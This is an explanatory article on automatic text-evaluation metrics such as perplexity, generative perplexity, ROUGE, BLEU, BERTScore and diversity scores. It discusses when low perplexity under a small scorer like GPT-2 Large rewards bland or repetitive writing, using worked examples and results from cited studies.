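# Judging text quality with weaker language models, and when it rewards bland writing

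## What the scores measure

Automatic text evaluation uses a computer program, instead of a human reader, to grade machine-written text. Researchers use it because experiments on language models produce more text than people can read. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making a model write about a chosen topic or avoid toxic language, and the comparison involved grading hundreds of thousands of short texts.

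Scores that take little compute come in three kinds. The first uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The second measures how much a text shares with a *reference text*, which a person wrote for the same purpose. The third measures variety, within one text or across many. Each score measures its property exactly, but none measures quality itself. Whether a score is a useful proxy for quality depends on which features of the text the calculation captures and which it leaves out.

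### Surprisal and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score existing text, the program runs the same calculation at each position and records the probability of the token that came next. The model that supplies these probabilities is the *scorer*, and its parameters stay fixed. The model that produced the text is the *writer*.

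The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token that was certain has surprisal 0. At probability 0.5 the surprisal is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61 (these are natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat). *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

The exponential turns the average back into something like a count. A perplexity of 8 means the scorer was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1.

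Suppose a notice begins "The committee will meet" and two writers each add four words. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Continuation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at a later date" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.87 | about 2.4 |
| "at the disused brewery" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.07 | about 8.0 |

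The four surprisals for the vague version are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average is 0.87, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is about 2.4. The surprisals for the specific version are 0.69, 1.39, 4.61 and 1.61, and the word "disused" accounts for more than half of their total. If the model had assigned that word a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would have been 3.6.

"Disused" is also the word committee members need to identify the brewery. Its low probability and its usefulness are related, because a word that readers can predict from the context adds little to what they know. But a misprint or a false address in the same position would also have a low probability and would raise the perplexity in the same way.

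A text is *bland* when it is more predictable and less specific than another available text that would serve the reader better. For a member who has to find the room, "at a later date" is bland if another version correctly names a brewery as the meeting place. If the committee has not yet chosen a place, "at a later date" is accurate and the version naming the brewery is made up.

Perplexity depends on tokenization and context as well as on the scorer and the text. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a Hugging Face documentation page, warns that the way a model splits text into tokens changes the result, and gives an example of the effect of context. GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test set, is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of that length, and 16.44 when the blocks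 overlap by half, so that most tokens have more text before them. Two perplexities are therefore comparable only when the scorer, the tokens and the method of dividing the text into blocks are the same.

### Testing the scorer and testing the writer

Perplexity was first used to test language models. Researchers compute each model's perplexity on the same held-out text, which is human writing that was not in the models' training data. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

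*Generative perplexity* is meant to grade the writer. The researcher draws samples from the writer and computes their perplexity under a separate, frozen scorer, so the scorer stays the same while the texts vary. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open CDLM* that this is different from the writer's own held-out perplexity, although both are often abbreviated as PPL.

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), an early evaluation toolkit, measured both the surprisal of real text under the generator and the surprisal of generated text under an outside model, called the oracle. The oracle was a small neural network with random parameters. That experiment treated it as the true source of the data, so its probabilities were correct by definition. When the outside model is GPT-2 Large and the target is human prose, the probabilities are not guaranteed to be correct.

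Generative perplexity is most common in work on diffusion language models, which start from noise or a fully masked sequence and refine many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Franca and Tong (2026) explain in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that computing the exact probability of a finished text is generally infeasible for these models, so researchers cannot measure held-out perplexity directly and score samples instead. The usual scorer is GPT-2 Large. Small diffusion models mostly train on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages used to train GPT-2, so GPT-2 Large can serve as a rough model of the data that the diffusion models try to match (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026, *Generative Frontiers*). Scoring also takes little compute, since each text needs only one pass through the scorer. A typical paper that uses the score, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from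 Snapshots* (2026), justifies it on the ground that lower values go with higher perceived fluency.

### The two parts of a generative perplexity

Write G for the writer's distribution over whole texts and R for the scorer's. The average surprisal of the writer's texts under the scorer then splits exactly into two parts:

average of −log R(x) over texts x from G = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

The decomposition holds because, for any text x, −log R(x) equals −log G(x) plus log(G(x)/R(x)), and averaging both sides over the writer's texts gives the two terms. Dividing the average of −log R(x) by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives generative perplexity.

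The first term, H(G), is the writer's *entropy*, the average surprisal of its texts under its own probabilities. It is zero for a writer that always produces the same text and large for one that spreads its output over many different texts. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from writer to scorer, the extra average surprisal due to the scorer's probabilities differing from the writer's. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

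A low score can come from either term. In an invented world with only three texts, A, B and C, a scorer gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Using base-2 logarithms, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits.

| Writer | Share of A, B, C | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Same shares as the scorer | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
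| Never writes C | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Writes only A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From the starting point, a developer can lower the score to 1.5 either by making the writer match the scorer exactly or by making it lose one of its three texts and move further from the scorer. The writer that produces only A has the best score in the table but also the largest divergence. In general, no writer can score better than one that always produces the scorer's most probable text.

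Small changes in entropy can noticeably change generative perplexity. Pynadath and colleagues note that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by δ nats per token, generative perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ. A fall of 0.1 nats therefore lowers the score by about a tenth. Lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, can produce such a fall without any change to the model. As an extreme case, Jiang and colleagues put together 512 copies of one passage from OpenWebText, which had a generative perplexity of 6.43 under GPT-2 Large, compared with 15.14 for 512 ordinary passages.

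Held-out perplexity splits in the same way. If P is the distribution of human text, the average surprisal is H(P) + KL(P‖R). H(P) is the same for every model, so any difference between two models comes from the divergence. Franca and Tong add that this divergence runs in the opposite direction. The held-out test averages over what people write, so it penalizes a model for every kind of human text to which the model gave a low probability. The generative test averages over what the writer produces, so it doesn't penalize the writer for leaving out a kind of text, such as C in the third row.

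The second term measures the writer's distance from the scorer, not from human writing. Even a writer that reproduced human prose perfectly would have a positive divergence from GPT-2 Large, because GPT-2 Large reproduces it imperfectly. This matters most with a *weak scorer*, one that is smaller, older or less capable than the writer of the text. Suppose a text states that the chemical symbol for tungsten is W. A capable model gives "W" a probability near 1. A scorer that never learned this fact spreads its probability over several letters, so the correct answer has a high surprisal.

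A model is weak in this sense only relative to another model. GPT-2 Large is very weak compared with a commercial chat model of 2026, but not compared with the diffusion models of about 150 million parameters that Pynadath and colleagues discuss.

### Overlap with a reference text

Overlap metrics compare a text with an example written by a person, instead of using a scorer's probabilities. Most of them count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words, such as unigrams (single words) and bigrams (pairs).

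ROUGE is the standard family of scores for summaries. The paper that introduced it, *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), describes it as a count of the units that a machine summary shares with "ideal" summaries by humans. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference text's n-grams that also occur in the output, so it measures recall. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The paper illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate contains one of the three reference bigrams ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2 is 1/3 for both, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L is 3/4 for the first and 2/4 for the second.

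BLEU, from machine translation, works in the opposite direction and measures the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference text. Each occurrence of a word in the reference can be matched only once, so the output "cars cars cars" gets one match out of three against a text that mentions cars once. BLEU combines the shares for several lengths of n-gram, usually one to four, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows how BLEU can misjudge paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two words with the reference and the second only one.

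Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to credit words that are similar in meaning even when the strings differ, such as "imported" and "foreign". A neural network turns each token in the output and the reference text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence. The program then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. The average similarity over the reference's tokens is the recall, the average over the output's tokens is the precision, and the usual score combines the two. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more, on the assumption that they better indicate whether two sentences match. On translations and image captions from 363 systems, Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human ratings more closely than earlier metrics did.

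BERTScore doesn't require identical words, but it still compares the output with a reference text. If the reference leaves out a useful fact, an output that includes the fact gains nothing for it under ROUGE, and under BLEU the extra words lower the share that matches. A good text that uses a different style or selects different facts can therefore score lower than a worse text that resembles the reference. A weak judge isn't the cause of this fault, since ROUGE and BLEU don't use a model to judge the text.

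### Counting variety

Diversity metrics began as a guard against repetitive model output. Three of them can be computed on a single text, and "the dog saw the dog" is enough to illustrate all three.

The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A five-word text with three different words has a ratio of 0.6. Longer texts tend to have lower ratios because words such as "the" repeat, so comparisons need texts of similar length.

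*Distinct-n* does the same for n-grams. *ReviewAgents* (2025), a study of machine-written peer reviews, defines it as the number of unique n-grams divided by the total number. The example has four bigrams, and "the dog" occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 3/4. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, treats such counts as a general form of the type-token ratio.

*Unigram entropy* depends on how many different words a text uses and how often each one appears. It equals −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is word w's share of the text. In the example, "the" and "dog" each have a share of 0.4 and "saw" has 0.2, which gives 1.05 nats, compared with 1.61 if all five words were different. Higher entropy is not always better. Pynadath and colleagues measured a mean of 5.43 nats in the human texts of OpenWebText, with most texts between 5.2 and 5.7, and they advise comparing models within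 that range. They also use unigram entropy as a rough stand-in for H(G), the writer's entropy in the identity above. It is rough because it is calculated on one text at a time and ignores word order.

Other metrics compare a model's outputs with each other. To compute *Self-BLEU*, Zhu and colleagues scored each output with BLEU, using all the other outputs as reference texts, and averaged the results. Self-BLEU is 1 if a model returns the same sentence to every request and 0 if no two outputs share a word, so high values mean low variety. Some studies flip the scale. *ReviewAgents*, for example, reports an inverse Self-BLEU in which higher values mean more diversity.

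*Embedding similarity* measures how close texts are in meaning, rather than how many words they share. Macocco and colleagues used the network Sentence-BERT to turn each text into one embedding, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and values near 0 mean that they are unrelated. A sentence about the population of London and the opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit scored −0.06, while a sentence about carrots as a source of vitamin A and a string of "carrots are carrot" scored 0.47. Comparing an output with its prompt in the same way gives a rough check that the output stayed on the subject.

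| Score | Needs a human reference text | Needs a neural model | Value usually taken as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | no | yes, a language model | low |
| ROUGE | yes | no | high |
| BLEU | yes | no | high |
| BERTScore | yes | yes, for embeddings | high |
| Type-token ratio | no | no | high |
| Distinct-n | no | no | high |
| Unigram entropy | no | no | near that of human text |
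| Self-BLEU | no | no | low |
| Embedding similarity between outputs | no | yes, for embeddings | low |

### What "quality" means from one study to the next

All these scores are trusted because they agree with some judgment of quality, but "quality" can refer to at least four different judgments. *Fluency* is whether a text reads as natural, grammatical language. *Informativeness* is how much it tells readers that is true, relevant and new to them. *Originality* is how much it differs from what would usually be written in its place. *Overall preference* is which of two texts a person picks when free to consider everything.

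Fluency, informativeness, originality and reader preference are different qualities, and a text can easily have one without another. "The committee will meet at a later date" is fluent but conveys almost no information. A railway timetable is informative with no originality. Preference depends on the reader and the occasion, so it cannot be a fixed sum of the other three.

Macocco and colleagues give five short outputs with their perplexities under OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The lowest is 4.29, for "Carrots are carrot" repeated many times. Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of beta-carotene score 5.15. A sentence giving London's exact population at the 2011 census scores 14.41, and the output about a fairy-tale rabbit scores 17.47. The highest is 50.31, for "What is the sound of the carrot?", which is faultless English. The researchers attribute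 this partly to its short length, since an unexpected word affects the score more when there is little other text.

Five examples prove nothing about averages, but if anything, their order follows how unusual the text is. It does not follow fluency, because the only broken text comes first, or informativeness, because an empty repetition is at one end and an idle question is at the other. A weak scorer is not an obvious cause, since OLMo2-13B is larger than three of the four writing models in the study. The problem is treating probability as quality, which a larger scorer would not fix by itself.

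Studies also differ in what they count as the right answer. To check fluency, Macocco and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that follows written instructions to rate or compare texts. They told it to score each text from 0 to 2 and to disregard informativeness, so a vague phrase like "at a later date" would deserve full marks. Zhu and colleagues treated quality as resemblance to natural language or to the training data, and for Zhang and colleagues the goal was to match the meaning of a reference text. Franca and Tong collected human preferences, but their nine raters compared 35-word openings and chose the one with better fluency, coherence and local structure. Such a short opening from an unprompted web text has little room to be informative, so agreement with those raters would mainly show that a score measures fluency.

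## The case for a small, fixed scorer

The case for GPT-2 Large as a scorer is that experiments need some agreed score, and this one has practical advantages that a better judge may lack. This argument doesn't depend on the model recognizing good writing.

The first advantage of a small scorer is that it needs little compute. *RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for diffusion language models to write texts longer than those they trained on. Its main comparison covers 63 combinations of model, method and length with 1,000 samples each, or roughly 260 million tokens. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, is small enough to score that much text without much compute. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) wanted to grade partial answers while a model was still writing them, and they ruled out LLM judges as too expensive.

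The score is also repeatable because the calculation involves no sampling. The same weights and text give the same number, apart from rounding. Anyone can download the weights and check which token raised the score. A commercial LLM judge may change or disappear, and its ratings depend on how the researcher words the instructions. Average scores are also stable across new samples of text if there are enough of them. When Guo and colleagues repeated one 8,192-token experiment with three random seeds, the mean perplexity was 18.27 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

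GPT-2's weights have not changed since 2019, so readers can in principle compare a result from 2026 with one from 2021, provided both papers prepared the texts in the same way. A separate scorer also shares no parameters with the model under test. If a model graded its samples by its own probabilities, a developer could raise the grade just by making the model more confident. With a frozen outside scorer, the score changes only if the text does. The two models may still have been trained on similar data.

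### From controlled generation to current practice

The habit of using a small, fixed scorer comes largely from controlled generation, which is research on making a model write about a given topic, in a given mood or without toxic language. PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model of 2019, pushed GPT-2's internal activations towards a topic or sentiment as it wrote. Pushing too hard ruined the prose, so its developers measured fluency with human ratings and with perplexity under the original GPT, an older and smaller model. DExperts, a detoxification method from 2021, shifted GPT-2 Large's next-token probabilities towards those of a model fine-tuned on non-toxic text and away from those of one fine-tuned on toxic text. Its developers measured fluency with perplexity under GPT-2 XL, which was larger than the model they were controlling. Scorer and writer were close in ability at the time, and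 researchers wanted to know whether the control method had broken the language. Perplexity is better at detecting that kind of damage than at ranking good texts.

In October 2026 researchers were still using GPT-2 Large, but alongside other checks. Guo and colleagues report perplexity together with unigram entropy and the share of repeated four-word sequences. For their main models, they flag any result with a mean entropy below 5 and exclude it when they mark the best scores. At 8,192 tokens, one unmodified model had a perplexity of 1.36, which would look very good on its own, but its entropy was 0.94 and 43% of its four-word sequences were repeats.

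Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*, use an even longer list of checks. They study remasking, in which a diffusion model erases tokens it has already written and fills them in again. They vary how early in the process remasking starts, and they add a grammar classifier and an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, which compares each text with one written without remasking. These are their results for a model called SEDD-medium:

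| Remasking starts | Perplexity | Entropy | Grammar score | Judge's preference over no remasking | Change in repeated 7-token sequences (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 33.12 | 7.57 | 0.285 | – | – |
| after 90% of steps | 32.73 | 7.57 | 0.285 | 51.5% | −0.005 |
| after 50% | 27.52 | 7.52 | 0.335 | 62.0% | +0.025 |
| after 10% | 12.24 | 6.42 | 0.336 | 53.3% | +1.405 |

Their entropy is on a different scale from that of Guo and colleagues. From the first row to the third, perplexity falls and the judge also finds that the text has improved. In the last row, perplexity falls further, by more than half, but most of the judge's preference disappears. Someone defending the score can accept these results and argue that the moderate fall was a real improvement, while the drop in entropy was a warning not to trust the steep fall.

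Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use perplexity in *VISPA* much as the PPLM developers did. Their system answers moral and medical questions from several standpoints. It picks the six most relevant values, such as fairness or tradition, from a list of 31. For each value, it steers a Llama model to write a comment by adding a direction to the model's internal activations. A second model then writes the final answer from these comments. The steered text had a perplexity of 16.05, compared with 13.98 without steering, and Zheng and colleagues describe this increase as "minimal degradation".

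A rise from 13.98 to 16.05 is small, about 15% or 0.14 nats per token. In the Hugging Face example, changing how the blocks overlap moved GPT-2 Large's score on a single test set by 0.17 nats. So the result is decent evidence that steering did not wreck the language in general.

The average perplexity is weaker evidence than it could have been. The paper doesn't name the scorer, so nobody can repeat the measurement or compare it with another study. An average can also hide failures in some of the texts. The gibberish rate was 0.7% for the default steering method and 11.9% for a simpler one, and the default method's rate ranged from zero for spirituality to 11.8% for truthfulness. The default method also had a repetition rate of 17.3%, with no unsteered figure to compare it with. Repetition tends to lower perplexity and gibberish tends to raise it, so their effects on the average can partly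 cancel out. The human evaluation doesn't resolve this, because evaluators were asked which answer better reflected pluralistic values, not which was more fluent. In other steering experiments, perplexity has sometimes failed to track fluency.

### A floor, not a target

In VISPA, a large rise in the score would have been a warning, but minimizing the score was not a goal. More generally, a text should be probable enough to rule out nonsense, and extra probability beyond that point should earn little or nothing.

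Shi and colleagues tested this on questions with right answers. They took 500 problems from each of three sets covering school mathematics, science and mixed reasoning, and had Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, write 100 answers to each. They labelled an answer correct if its log-probability was above a threshold, and varied the threshold. Accuracy rose quickly as the threshold increased to −2.5, because very improbable answers were mostly wrong. It was roughly flat between −2.5 and −1, and fell markedly above −1. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the flat stretch corresponds to perplexities between about 12 and 2.7.

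The fall at the highest thresholds occurs because the rule rejects more correct answers as the threshold rises, and a high enough threshold would reject everything. The fall does not mean that the most probable answers were worse than the middling ones. Shi and colleagues observed that, among answers with similar meanings, higher probability generally went with correctness.

Shi and colleagues sorted 100 answers to one mathematics problem into ten groups by meaning. Of the 100 answers, 22 were correct, and nine of the groups contained at least one correct answer. Choosing the most probable answers therefore tends to return the same few solutions. In a wider test, they kept 25 of 100 answers per problem. The 25 most probable answers included a correct one for 92% of problems, compared with up to 95% when they took the most probable answer from each of 25 groups.

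Their decoding method turns the floor into a constraint:

maximize diversity(y) subject to quality(y) ≥ ε

Here y is a candidate answer, and quality(y) is a score based on its probability. The floor ε is a fixed fraction of the lowest quality score reached by an answer built by always choosing the most probable next token. The program discards any candidate that scores below ε. Another formula gives some credit for probability above the floor but balances it against diversity. The quality score is capped so that a few tokens with extremely high probability cannot dominate it.

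Probability did surprisingly well against methods that need more computation. LLM judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters graded the answers with accuracies of 0.74 and 0.77, which Shi and colleagues call comparable to the threshold rule. A 70-billion-parameter judge reached 0.82. However, the probabilities came from the model that wrote the answers, not a separate scorer, and getting a mathematics problem right is different from writing well. The study supports using probability as a floor, but it doesn't show where to set that floor for an essay scored by GPT-2 Large.

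### Can a smaller model be closer to a human reader?

A bolder argument for a small scorer is that it may stand in for a human reader better than a large one does, which would make it more than a compromise.

The evidence comes from psycholinguistics, where researchers use surprisal to predict reading times because people tend to read a word faster when the context makes it likely. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two datasets. One contained the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the other contained eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper editorials. For each model, Oh and Schuler predicted the times from simple features such as word length, then measured how much adding the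 model's surprisal improved the prediction.

In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and the fit got worse with each increase in size. GPT-2 Large came third of the four GPT-2 models. Taken at face value, the result is a reason to use GPT-2 Small instead of the usual scorer.

The main reason is that large models predict names, other nouns and adjectives better than people can. A large model predicts "Presley" very easily after "Elvis", whereas earlier experiments found that people take longer over famous names than over common nouns, because a name calls up associations. The smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits of surprisal on the word classes behind the effect, which is a factor of more than four in probability. Oh and Schuler suggest that the large models draw on knowledge from far more text than any person could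 read. If so, a weak scorer's ignorance is partly an advantage, since many readers lack the same knowledge.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern but changed the explanation. Oh (2023) found in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* that, for most model sizes, surprisal fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens and then fit them less well. Models also needed a certain capacity to do well, so using a weaker model helps only up to a point. GPT-2's training set had an estimated 15 billion tokens, well past the two billion that worked best.

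*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects another possible explanation, that the large models had seen the test stories during training. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, the effect persisted in models whose training data had been filtered to exclude such texts. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the pattern to brain scans.

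Michaelov and Levy (2026) raise the most awkward objection for defenders of small scorers in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They argue that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. The eye usually leaves a word within 250 milliseconds, probably too soon for the reader to have worked out the full meaning of what came before. To test this idea, they measured how closely surprisal from models at many stages of training tracked two-word frequencies, and how closely it tracked reading times. For the time spent on a word before the eye first left it, the correlation between these two measures in one model family was 0.993 on one dataset and 0.967 on another.

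On this account, small models do well because they resemble a table of word pairs. Such a table can't show that a paragraph contradicts the one before it, so the resemblance is little reason to trust small models to judge an essay. Michaelov and Levy add that stronger models do better on some other measures of language processing, so which model is "closer to a human reader" depends on which human response one measures.

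Reading time measures effort, so even a perfect prediction of it would not measure quality. If less effort always meant better text, "at a later date" would be better than "at the disused brewery". The experiments also compared words within published stories and editorials, and did not test whether the texts people read fastest were the best ones. The reading-time evidence therefore counters part of the objection to weak scorers, because it shows that knowing more does not automatically make a scorer more like a reader, but it does not justify treating probability as quality.

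There is also some evidence that small models score text unreliably. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) tested scores based on the shape of a model's internal representations of a text. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer gave noisy and inconsistent rankings. Those scores are not perplexities, so the result may not apply here, but GPT-2 Large is well below that size.

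### When the score is safe to use

The texts being compared should be of similar length, because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. Shi and colleagues found that after the twentieth token, average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten further tokens, which favours longer answers. Guo and colleagues therefore compare methods only within the same model and length. In Yusupov and colleagues' study, several geometric scores seemed to distinguish one writing model from another, but lost most of that ability once the researchers removed the effect of length.

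The texts being compared should also match in domain and style. A weather report will usually have lower perplexity than a poem, but that is no reason to prefer the report. The safest comparison is between two sets of answers to the same prompts, with the same kind of text expected from both.

Nobody should optimize against the score. This rules out deliberate attacks, but also choosing a sampling temperature or a design because it gives the lowest perplexity. When Guo and colleagues removed one component of their method, perplexity fell from 18.37 to 13.67, but repeated four-word sequences rose from 6.2% to 9.5%. A developer looking only at perplexity would have removed the component.

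The score therefore needs a separate check for repetition, even when perplexity looks normal. In another of their tests, a model continued Wikipedia articles using four versions of its attention mechanism, which determines what earlier text it can draw on. The human continuations had a perplexity of 15.95, and only 0.13% of their four-word sequences were repeats. In the version with the closest perplexity, 20.32, 7.3% were repeats. Across the four versions, the ranking by perplexity was the exact reverse of the ranking by repetition.

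## The case that the most probable text is not the best

Critics of perplexity argue that as texts become more probable, readers like them better up to a point and then like them less. Researchers who treat perplexity as a floor assume only that extra probability beyond a certain point does little good. Most of the critics' evidence comes from models scoring their own output, so a weak scorer cannot explain why readers like the most probable texts less.

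### Generic replies

Neural dialogue systems of the mid-2010s learned from pairs of consecutive lines in sources such as film subtitles, then searched for the most probable reply to each message. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) looked at the replies that one such system ranked highest. For the question "what is your name?", the reply "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91 per token, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert". Taken as natural logarithms, these values correspond to perplexities of about 2.5 and 4.7. On test messages from film scripts, four stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the system's replies.

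This happens partly because "I don't know" is common, occurring in 0.45% of the training sentences, and partly because specific replies split the probability among themselves. Suppose that 90% of people who hear the question give a name, spread evenly over 100 names, and 10% say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of 0.9%, so "I don't know" is the most probable reply even though most people would give a name.

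The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed was to subtract some credit for being probable in general. For a message S and a reply T,

score(T) = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In an invented example, "I don't know" has a log-probability of −4 after the message and −5 in general, while "My name is Robert" has −6 and −12. With λ at 0.5 the scores are −1.5 and 0, so the specific reply wins. By Bayes' theorem, the same score can also be written, up to a constant, as

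(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The second term measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a later account of the method, explains that "I don't know" scores poorly on this term because it could answer almost any message.

The first formula also penalizes ordinary fluent language, and it sometimes selected ungrammatical replies. One fix was to penalize only the first few words. Another was to generate a long list of candidates with the ordinary model, then rerank them with the second formula. On Twitter conversations, reranking raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270 and BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22. Human judges compared the reranked replies with the ordinary model's on 1,000 messages and favoured the reranked ones by an average of 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.14.

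The human result is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues told these judges to prefer specific replies over generic ones. They had also chosen the test conversations partly for being interesting, which lowered the BLEU scores of dull replies. The experiment shows that the method made replies more specific, but it is weaker evidence of what readers prefer without instructions. A specific reply is also not always better. The program has no name, so "My name is Robert" is made up. But the comparison clearly shows that a likelihood score can be highest for the reply that tells the reader least. Li and colleagues chose not to report perplexity because they had designed their method to move away from the standard model's choices.

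According to the survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), the problem extends beyond dialogue. Training treats one next token as correct at each position, which cannot capture the variety of things a person might reasonably say. Much of the later work has gone into decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.

### Human text is not at the peak

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared decoding methods by having GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web documents from their opening words. They then computed the perplexity of each continuation under the same model.

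Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. Plain sampling draws from all tokens according to their probabilities, and top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable. Holtzman and colleagues introduced *nucleus sampling*, which draws from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set grows when the probability is spread over more tokens.

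| Text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

If lower perplexity always meant better text, beam search would rank first in the table and human writing fourth. In one example, beam search continued a story about English-speaking unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, so these loops sustain themselves. This held for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones.

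The human continuations were much less probable than the text beam search found, which is evidence against the idea that beam search had simply missed some excellent text with an even higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is intrinsic to language. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation avoid stating the obvious, and a writer who avoids it will regularly choose words to which a model assigns low probability. If their conjecture is right, training a larger model in the same way is unlikely to close the gap.

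A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap between human text and the most probable text is that people vary in what they write. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but nobody would expect to see it, because there are more than 10²⁷ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails. All heads has an average surprisal of 0.51 nats per flip, compared with 0.67 for a typical sequence. This difference arises without any intent to be informative, so a similar gap in human text doesn't by itself confirm the explanation from Grice.

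Holtzman and colleagues concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible. They cite nucleus sampling's top score on HUSE, a measure of how hard it is to tell human from machine text. But HUSE tells them apart using both human ratings of how typical a text seems and the model's own probability for it. A method whose texts are too probable therefore loses points however people rate them, so HUSE is not independent evidence that readers dislike high probability.

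### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested how a text's probability relates to its quality. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-probability until about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the *likelihood trap*.

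Their main experiments used GPT-2 Large and 30-token continuations. If the 100 rated texts were also 30 tokens long, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. They show three continuations of a prompt about a company's phone menu. The one with a log-probability of −229 (a perplexity of roughly 2,100) is gibberish, the one at −86 (roughly 18) is reasonable, and the one at −23 (roughly 2.2) soon starts repeating the prompt.

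The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the exact turning point. The curve has only about twenty plotted values, each an average of five texts. In a follow-up with the same kind of rating task, agreement between raters was 0.196 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, but separate groups of raters ranked the decoding methods consistently.

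A language model that samples normally may seldom produce text so probable that its ratings fall. For one prompt, 99.5% of plain samples lay below the turning point, in the range where higher probability went with better ratings. For some prompts, though, nearly half of the samples lay above it. The danger is greater for a program that searches for probable text, or a developer who keeps adjusting a system to lower its perplexity.

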